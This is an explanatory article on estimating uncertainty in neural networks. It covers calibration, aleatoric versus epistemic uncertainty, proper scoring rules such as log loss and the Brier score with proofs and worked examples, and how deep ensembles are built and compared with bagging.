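# Ensembles and proper scoring rules for estimating uncertainty in neural networks

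## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means having a model output, with each prediction, a measure of how likely that prediction is to be wrong. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the known answers on a set of examples. A network that labels photographs will label any photograph, including a badly blurred one or one of an object absent from the training examples, so the label alone does not help a user decide when to trust it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. If its detection network cannot confidently determine whether the road ahead is obstructed, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. A hospital could likewise pass low-confidence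 diagnoses to a doctor.

One influential way to get such a measure is to train several networks and average their predictions, which engineers had long done to win accuracy contests. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) tested whether this also gives good uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, still rates deep ensembles as the gold standard.

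### From raw scores to a predictive distribution

A neural network's simplest output is a single answer, such as "dog" or "21.4 degrees". The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) contrast such point-wise outputs with outputs that spread probability over all the possible answers. The probabilities for one input form the model's predictive distribution, and the more widely they are spread, the less certain the prediction.

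A classifier is a network that picks one of $K$ labels. Its last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each label, a number (or "logit") that can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The predicted label is "cat", and the confidence, which is the highest probability, is 67%. Researchers often summarize the whole distribution with its entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ labels are equally probable. Here the entropy is 0.83 out of a possible 1.10.

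Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 keeps "cat" as the predicted label but raises the confidence to 95%. The label depends only on the order of the scores, while the confidence depends on the distances between them, so training can produce a network that predicts the right label with badly wrong confidence.

In regression the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and an ordinary network outputs a single estimate. To get a distribution, the designer gives the network two outputs for each input $x$, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and treats them as the parameters of a Gaussian, or bell curve. A mean of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 puts about 95% of the probability between 16 and 24. Because the variance depends on the input, the error bars can be narrow on a settled summer day and wide when a storm front is near. Valdenegro-Toro also describes networks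 that avoid assuming a bell curve by outputting a few quantiles instead, such as the values that the answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

### Noise and ignorance

A probability of 50% can reflect randomness or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), but no amount of study would help them predict the next flip of a fair coin.

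The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. The Swahili word is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. Noisy sensors and disagreement among the people who label the images produce aleatoric uncertainty, while small training sets, rare classes and gaps in coverage produce epistemic uncertainty. The terms spread in machine learning after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

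The difference matters whenever a user can do something other than accept the prediction. Collecting and labelling more examples is worth the money if the uncertainty is epistemic, but mostly a waste if it is aleatoric. A single predictive distribution does not show which kind is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally plausible, averaging over all of them gives a one-half chance of heads, the same as for a coin known to be fair. To tell ignorance of the bias from knowledge that the coin is fair, one has to look at how much the plausible models differ before averaging them. An ensemble keeps this information because each of its networks makes its own prediction.

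The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model sees one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it sees two, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears with a better description of the input. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet remains after any amount of data from the setting where the model will be used, although a single observation obtained by other means removes it. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction, points to conflicting definitions. For example, if two candidate models remain and are fully certain of opposite answers, epistemic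 uncertainty is at its maximum when it means disagreement between models, but close to zero when it means the number of models remaining. The working definitions are still usable as long as one fixes the model, its inputs and the kind of data that one could still collect.

### What a good estimate has to do

Nobody can check an uncertainty estimate directly, because a dataset normally records what each image shows and not the true probability of each possible label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore looked at two testable properties.

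One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. This is a statement about the long run, so one confident mistake proves little. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a photograph that the image classifier EfficientNet wrongly labelled "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty; a perfectly calibrated classifier would still be wrong on about one in eight such predictions.

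The other property is that uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs. In distribution shift, the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same, as when a network trained on road signs in clear weather has to classify them in fog. Its confidence should fall along with its accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from training, and often none of the known labels applies to it. For example, a letter is OOD for a network that recognises digits. No digit would be correct, so the network should spread its probability over all ten.

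Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee that a network will be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a network with one input and two classes, trained on a narrow range of inputs. Outside that range the raw score keeps growing, and the softmax turns a large score into a probability of almost 1, so the network labels points far from the training data with near-total confidence. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the desired behaviour with a network trained on a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Outside that interval its predictions become wrong, but its predicted standard deviation also increases, which warns the user.

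### The image sets that recur

Experiments on these two properties keep returning to a handful of public image collections:

- MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits. NotMNIST, with letters in images of the same size, supplies OOD inputs for networks trained on it.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold colour photographs of animals and objects, 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds digits from house numbers in Google Street View. The images have the same size as those in CIFAR-10, so researchers can train on one set and use the other as OOD inputs.
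- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also split it into dogs, for training, and everything else, as unknown classes.
- ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are corrupted versions of the test images, with damage such as blur or noise at five levels of severity. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use 19 types of corruption, which makes 95 shifted copies of ImageNet. The CIFAR versions are still in service as graded tests, for instance in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026).

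Hekler and colleagues add two sets of real photographs that have ImageNet labels but differ from the original test images. The shift is mild in ImageNet-V2 and severe in ImageNet-A.

### Accurate and miscalibrated

A more accurate network can be worse calibrated. In the best-known demonstration, Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to compare LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet designed in 2016. The ResNet mislabeled 30.6% of test images, compared with 44.9% for LeNet. But the ResNet's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average, mostly by being too high, while LeNet's differed by 4.9 points.

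Guo and colleagues proposed a mechanism but did not claim to have established the cause. Once a network labels nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of those labels closer to 1, and a larger network has more capacity to do this. In one run on CIFAR-100, the loss on the test images rose for a long stretch, a sign that the probabilities were getting worse, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

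That finding describes networks from 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend toward worse calibration in newer or more accurate image models, and two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. Hekler and colleagues then found the opposite error in the latest models, which were less confident than their accuracy warranted. ConvNeXt was more accurate on ImageNet than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger (9.4 points against 3.8). High accuracy is still no evidence that a model's probabilities are trustworthy.

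### The approaches of 2016 and an alternative

Around 2016 most research on uncertainty in neural networks was Bayesian. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. The designer starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$, and the training data $D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours the weights that explain the data well. A prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights:

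$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) compares averaging predictions over a network's possible weights to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Where the data leave the weights undetermined, those networks differ and the averaged prediction spreads out, reflecting epistemic uncertainty. The average is an integral over what may be millions of weights, and researchers approximate it because nobody can compute it exactly for a network of practical size. The paper's method, Bayes by Backprop, gives each weight its own Gaussian with a learned mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters, and draws random weights from these Gaussians during training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that the quality of the result depends on the approximation and on a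 sensible prior, and that such networks are often harder to implement and slower to train.

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) gets a similar average out of an ordinary network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step to reduce overfitting. Normally all units stay on after training. Gal and Ghahramani kept the random switching on, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the outputs, using the spread between runs as a sign of uncertainty. They derived the procedure as an approximate form of Bayesian inference, and it works on existing networks trained with dropout without changing them. In one demonstration, they took a network trained on MNIST and gave it 12 images of a digit 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five "1", the next two "5" and the rest "7". For the images in the middle, the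 softmax output varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 over 100 runs, a clear sign that the "5" was close to a guess.

One can also interpret dropout as averaging many thinned-out networks that share weights. This interpretation led Lakshminarayanan and colleagues to try networks that share no weights. They trained several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. They trained each network on a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. They optionally added adversarial training, which mixes in copies of the training inputs with tiny changes chosen to raise the loss, so that predictions vary smoothly around each example.

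## What is a proper scoring rule, and why train on one?

Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. It will either rain or stay dry, and neither outcome alone can show whether 70% was right, so grading her means comparing many forecasts with what happened. A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast and its outcome, and her grade is the average of these numbers. Under a badly chosen rule, she could improve her grade by exaggerating. Brier, who proposed one of the two scores discussed below, saw this danger as early as 1950, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008).

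The same problem arises when training a neural network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so the network will learn to output exaggerated probabilities if those have the smallest expected loss.

### The definition and a worked example

Let $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$ be the true probabilities of the $K$ possible outcomes, $p$ the reported ones, and $\ell(p, k)$ the loss when outcome $k$ occurs. The expected loss of reporting $p$ is

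$$L(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \ell(p, k).$$

The standard definition comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They write scores as rewards; with the sign reversed, a scoring rule is proper if

$$L(q, q) \le L(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Under a proper rule no other report beats the truth, though some may tie with it. Under a strictly proper rule nothing ties. The literature on neural networks is looser with the words. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build the "only when $p = q$" condition into their definition of "proper", so their term means what Gneiting and Raftery call strictly proper.

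Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. The table gives the expected loss of four possible reports under four rules. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the report gave to the actual outcome. Absolute error is the distance between the reported chance of rain and the outcome, coded as 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and squared error is the square of that distance. Zero-one loss is 1 if the outcome reported as more probable fails to occur and 0 otherwise.

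| Reported chance | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster minimizes her expected log loss or squared error by reporting the probability she believes. Absolute error is improper because it rewards her for exaggerating. If she believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports $p$, her expected absolute error is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which is lowest when she reports certainty, $p = 1$. With two outcomes, this rule is equivalent to scoring her by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery use its counterpart for numerical outcomes, the linear score, as their example of a rule that has intuitive appeal but encourages overprediction of the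 most likely values.

Zero-one loss, the complement of accuracy, is the same for every report above 0.5, so a justified 0.7 and an overconfident 0.99 get the same score. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, therefore class it as proper but not strictly proper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says accuracy is not a proper scoring rule, but the disagreement is only about the word "proper".

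### Proofs for the log and Brier scores

For log loss, the claim is that $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ is smallest at $p = q$. Subtract the expected loss of the honest report and what remains is

$$L(p,q) - L(q,q) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k} = -\sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

with sums over the outcomes for which $q_k > 0$. The logarithm never exceeds its tangent line at 1, so $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Putting $t = p_k/q_k$ gives

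$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k (p_k - q_k) \le 0,$$

because the $q_k$ add up to 1 and the $p_k$ to at most 1. Hence no report has a lower expected loss than $q$, and a tie requires $p_k = q_k$ throughout. This result is Gibbs' inequality.

The Brier score extends squared error to $K$ labels. Code the outcome as a list $Y$ with a 1 for the label that occurred and 0s elsewhere, and add up $(p_k - Y_k)^2$ over the labels. Since $Y_k$ is 1 with probability $q_k$ and $Y_k^2 = Y_k$, expanding the square gives

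$$\mathbb{E}(p_k - Y_k)^2 = p_k^2 - 2p_k q_k + q_k = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k).$$

The report affects only the term $(p_k - q_k)^2$, which is zero exactly when $p_k = q_k$. With two labels, the sum is twice the squared error in the table. Dividing by the number of labels, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do, gives 0.21 again.

These proofs supply the argument for training on a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that if a model can represent the true distribution, the parameters with the best average score on a sample approach the true parameters as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which the score is the log score. Classifiers didn't need a new loss, because the usual softmax cross-entropy is log loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also observed that the old practice of training a classifier on squared error is justified, since it minimizes the Brier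 score. Networks that predict numbers needed a different loss, such as a Gaussian likelihood or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

### What the expected loss is made of

The lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve is that of the honest report, $e(q) = L(q,q)$, which statisticians call the entropy of the scoring rule. Reporting $p$ instead of $q$ adds $d(p,q) = L(p,q) - L(q,q)$, called the divergence. For log loss, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the Brier score, they are $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, known as the Gini index, and the squared distance between $p$ and $q$. In the rain example, a report of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.765, made up of 0.611 of entropy and 0.154 of divergence. The expected squared error in the probability of rain is 0.25, made up of 0.21 of entropy and 0.04 of divergence. Hofman and colleagues link entropy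 to aleatoric uncertainty and divergence to epistemic uncertainty, and use this split to build measures of both.

The entropy also determines the whole rule. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of a result by McCarthy and Savage, which has a simple picture for a yes-or-no event. Draw $e$ as a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. For any strictly proper loss it bends downward everywhere, like a hill. Now draw the tangent at the reported probability $p$. The height of that line above the true probability $q$ is the expected loss:

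$$L(p,q) = e(p) + e'(p)(q - p).$$

The tangent to a strictly concave curve lies above the curve except where they touch, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. The gap between the tangent and the curve is the divergence. For squared error, the curve is $p(1-p)$. Its tangent at 0.9 has a slope of −0.8, so its height at 0.7 is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, as in the table. Any other strictly concave curve would give another strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

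### Calibration and refinement

The divergence depends on $q$, which is unknown for real photographs. A different split uses only quantities that one can estimate from predictions and outcomes. Let $f(X)$ be the prediction for input $X$, and let $C$ be the actual frequencies of the outcomes among all inputs that receive the same prediction. For any proper loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

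Calibration error is the average divergence between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Refinement error is the uncertainty that would remain if every stated probability matched its observed frequency. This error is low when the predictions separate the cases well.

Suppose that half of all days are cloudy, with a 0.9 chance of rain, and half are mixed, with a 0.5 chance. Three forecasters work in this climate, and squared error grades them:

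| Forecaster | Cloudy days | Mixed days | Calibration error | Refinement error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Ann always quotes the long-run average, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she tells her listeners nothing about the day ahead. Cleo is miscalibrated, yet she scores better than Ann because she can tell the two kinds of day apart.

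Meteorologists usually split refinement error further, into the uncertainty of the climate (0.21 here) minus a resolution term (0.04 for Ben and Cleo, 0 for Ann). Sanders split the Brier score into calibration and refinement in 1963, and Murphy gave the three-part version in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg extended the idea to every proper score for yes-or-no events in the early 1980s, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes. Bröcker also proved that a better-informed forecaster, meaning one who could imitate the other's forecasts from her own, never has worse resolution.

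A low Brier score or log loss is therefore weak evidence of calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) objects to using proper scores as calibration measures because a complex model can reach a low loss through accuracy alone. Looking only at calibration is also a mistake, since it would rate Ann and Ben equally. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, using simulated data where they knew the true probability of every case. When they chose among tree-based models by the usual accuracy and calibration measures, the spread of the predicted probabilities could be a poor match for the spread of the true ones.

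The split also explains what recalibration can achieve. In recalibration, a designer passes a finished network's outputs through a correcting function fitted on fresh data. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a short proof that any such function changes only the calibration part of the loss. Recalibration could therefore turn Cleo's forecasts into Ben's, but it couldn't do the same for Ann's, because hers contain no information about which days were cloudy.

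### Log loss or Brier score?

The two common scores differ most on confident errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the example of a forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen, which has a squared error of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. Raising the forecast to 0.999 brings the squared error to just under its maximum of 1, while the log loss rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit. This makes log loss attractive where false certainty is dangerous, but it also means that one mislabeled test image can dominate the average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this instability as log loss's drawback.

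Squared error and log loss can even rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 97 of 100 images, but one is always 0.999 confident and the other is always 0.9 confident. The overconfident model has the better squared error on its chosen labels (0.030 against 0.034) but the worse log loss (0.208 against 0.171).

Squared error and log loss also differ on rare events. If a disease has a true probability of 1% and a model outputs 0.1%, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the excess squared error is only 0.00008. Outputting 50.9% for an event with a true probability of 50% gives the same excess. The excess log loss, however, is almost ninety times as large for the disease (0.014) as for the 50% event (0.00016).

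*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) explains proper scoring rules in terms of decisions. Suppose a doctor treats whenever the predicted probability of disease exceeds a threshold $c$. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing the disease is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, $c = 0.01$. Earlier work had shown that a proper score for yes-or-no events is, under mild conditions, a weighted average of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. Log loss uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 25 times larger at 0.01 than at 0.5. Accuracy puts all its weight on 0.5, where both errors are equally bad.

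Schneider and colleagues consider all these weightings pathological. They argue that log loss puts most emphasis on extreme cases in which one kind of error does almost no harm and a trivial policy would be good enough, while the Brier score reflects no knowledge of the application. They recommend choosing the weights based on how harmful each kind of error is expected to be, which gives another proper score. This is good advice for a hospital that knows how harmful its errors are, but it is less help to someone comparing general-purpose image classifiers, who has to assume some weighting anyway.

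Log loss depends only on the probability of the label that occurred. With more than two labels, the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong labels. For example, if the correct label has probability 0.6, the Brier score is 0.32 when a single wrong label has the remaining 0.4 and 0.24 when two wrong labels share it equally.

The slope of the loss matters in training as well as its value, because each update follows the slope. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier turns a raw score $z$ into a probability $p$ through the two-label softmax. The slope with respect to $z$ is $p - y$ for log loss, where $y$ is the outcome, and $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$ for squared error. When the network outputs 0.99 and the answer is no, the slope is 0.99 for log loss and about 0.02 for squared error. The correction under squared error is therefore about fifty times weaker, even though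 the prediction is almost as wrong as it can be.

### Why networks trained on a proper loss can still be overconfident

Properness concerns the expected loss under the true probabilities, but training minimizes the average loss on a finite set of examples. Suppose a training set has ten blurred photographs of a kind that shows a dog 70% of the time and a wolf otherwise, with seven labeled "dog" and three labeled "wolf". A small network that cannot tell the ten apart does best by outputting 0.7 for "dog", with an average log loss of 0.611. A large network can memorize each photograph and output almost 1 for its label, which brings the training loss close to zero. If it then outputs 0.99 for "dog" on a new photograph of the same kind, its expected loss is 1.39.

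Overfitting of this kind raised the test loss in the 2017 CIFAR-100 run by Guo and colleagues. They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Tuning those networks for accuracy alone would therefore have left the penalty too low for good probabilities.

Even when training minimizes the expected loss itself, rather than the average loss on a limited sample, calibration can fail if the model is too rigid. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input and no hidden layers. There is one input $x$, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for the class "no" and from −1 to 3 for the class "yes", and the classes are equally common. The true probability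 of "yes" is 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises through the middle region where the true probability is flat, so when it predicts slightly more than 0.5, the answer is "yes" only half of the time. The model could output a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but this has a higher loss because, like Ann's forecast, it does not separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

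The model in this example has no way to adjust its own outputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower the expected loss. If events predicted at 0.8 happen 70% of the time, replacing 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the expected loss. When every output already matches its frequency, no function can lower it further, because a proper loss is minimized in expectation by predicting the true frequency.

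Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so they also prove a version with error bounds. It allows only gentle adjustments, in which the amount added to the output changes no faster than the output itself. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in expected squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error $s$, the largest average product of the residual $y - f(x)$ and any function of the prediction that varies equally gently and stays between −1 and 1. Then

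$$s^2 \le G \le 2s.$$

For example, if no gentle adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.01, then $s$ is at most 0.1. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustment acts on the raw scores.

This condition is much weaker than finding the true probabilities, and it may explain why many large networks are well calibrated despite being far from perfect predictors. A deep network can implement a simple adjustment with a few extra layers, so such adjustments should no longer reduce the loss of a well-trained one. However, the condition applies to the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues argue that older image classifiers met it only on the small training sets they had memorized, whereas models trained on massive datasets have nearly equal training and test losses. They present this explanation as heuristic, and it remains a conjecture that training will produce an adjustment the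 network can represent.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked the two parts of the log loss, calibration error and refinement error, on held-out images while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their minima at different times, so the usual practice of keeping the version of the network with the lowest held-out loss gives a compromise that is optimal for neither. A linear classifier for two bell-shaped classes shows why the minima need not coincide. The direction of its weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the vector's length determines how confident it is. Calibration requires a length that matches how well the direction separates the classes, and training can easily make the vector too long.

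Their remedy is to keep the version with the lowest refinement error and correct its confidence afterwards. In practice, this means picking the epoch with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one fitted number. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ten training runs for each network and dataset, this gave a lower test loss than the standard procedure followed by the same correction. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, while results on small or easy datasets were noisier. Large pretrained models still have this problem, since fine-tuning usually passes over a small dataset many times and can spoil previously good calibration.

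### Does the choice of proper loss matter?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every strictly proper loss leads to the same probabilities. Researchers have recently tested whether these losses give different results in realistic training.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. For each of 7,076 questions, the model produced eight forecasts, and reinforcement learning made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The runs differed only in the scoring rule: log, Brier, spherical, or one of two members of the "beta" family, whose parameters determine which probabilities count most. The table shows the results on 965 new questions, with the calibration gap in percentage points.

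| Trained on | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 5.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 4.5 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 9.5 |
| No extra training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 11.0 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models each came first on their own score, but the margins were too small to support strong conclusions, since the main comparison used one training run per rule. The Beta(8,8) rule stands out, as it puts most of its weight near 0.5. Only about 27% of the training events happened, so this rule probably rewarded the model little for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one. The amount of text the models generated also differed by a factor of about seven across runs, which makes the rules even harder to compare.

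The differences are even slighter for small classifiers. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) introduced two new strictly proper losses and a variant with an added penalty, and found that all three performed close to cross-entropy on clean data. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 96.7% for the new losses and 96.3% for cross-entropy. *h-calibration* (2025) compared log loss and the Brier score for fitting a recalibrating function and found neither consistently better across 17 calibration measures.

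Corrupted labels made a far bigger difference in Sarkar's experiments. When he replaced 40% of the training labels for the digits with random wrong ones, a network trained with cross-entropy still reached 91.5% accuracy on clean test images, but its confidence was off by 39 points on average. With accuracy that high, the error must be mostly underconfidence. This probably happened because cross-entropy is proper. The right label appears only 60% of the time in the corrupted data, so a network that learns those frequencies accurately will be underconfident when the labels are clean. Training on absolute error, the improper rule from the rain example, gave 92.6% accuracy and a gap of under 3 points, because that rule pushes predictions toward certainty, which happened to offset the effect of the noise.

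## How is a deep ensemble built, and how well did it first work?

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training examples about equally well, and a single training run finds only one of them. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) proposed combining several similar networks to reduce the error that remained after tuning a single one on held-out data. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) reported that nearly all the top entries in the ImageNet contest were ensembles by 2015. One of them, GoogLeNet, was five percentage points more accurate than a single network of the same design.

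Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Two of their conference reviewers said the method was hardly new, though one of them expected it to become a good benchmark.

### The procedure

The algorithm takes an ordinary training program and runs it $M$ times:

1. Choose a network design and a strictly proper loss, which for a classifier is usually log loss.
2. Make $M$ copies of the network and give each one different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
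3. Train every copy on the whole training set, shuffled into a different random order for each. The copies exchange no information, so they can train at the same time on separate machines.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training to each run.
5. To make a prediction, run the input through all $M$ networks and average their probabilities with equal weights:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

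For numerical predictions, the members output bell curves and the ensemble combines those.

Lee and colleagues found that training the networks together on the loss of their average worked badly, even though users only see the average. Four small networks on CIFAR-10 reached 80.7% accuracy when trained separately, but 77.1% when trained together on their averaged probabilities, no better than a single network. On ImageNet, five jointly trained networks reached 49.8%, well below the 56.8% of one network alone.

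Lee and colleagues blamed a lack of diversity among the members. The gradient of the loss suggests another reason. When the members are trained together on the log loss of their average prediction, each member's usual update is multiplied by its share of the total probability the members give to the correct label. If two members give that label 0.9 and 0.01, the second, which is the one that needs correcting, receives only about 1% of its usual update.

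### Why every network sees all the data

The classic way to make the members of an ensemble differ is bagging, which trains each one on a different bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample consists of $N$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the $N$ training examples. The chance that a given example is never drawn is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e \approx 0.37$ for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

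Bagging is popular with decision trees. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite a result that the error of a random forest, an ensemble of randomized trees, has an upper bound that depends on the accuracy of the individual trees and the correlation between their predictions. Bagging lowers the correlation but also makes the individual models somewhat less accurate. The net effect can still be good if training would otherwise produce the same model every time. But neural networks already reach quite different solutions from different random starts, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles*. In the 2017 experiments, bagging made the results worse.

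Lee and colleagues had measured the effect on accuracy, using four networks for the CIFAR datasets and five for ImageNet. In their bagged ensembles, all members started from the same weights and differed only in their training data.

| Dataset and design | One network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
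| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Ensembles that used random starts alone did better in every comparison, and in the last row the bagged ensemble did worse than a single network. To test whether the missing examples or the duplicates lowered accuracy, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the drop to the missing examples.

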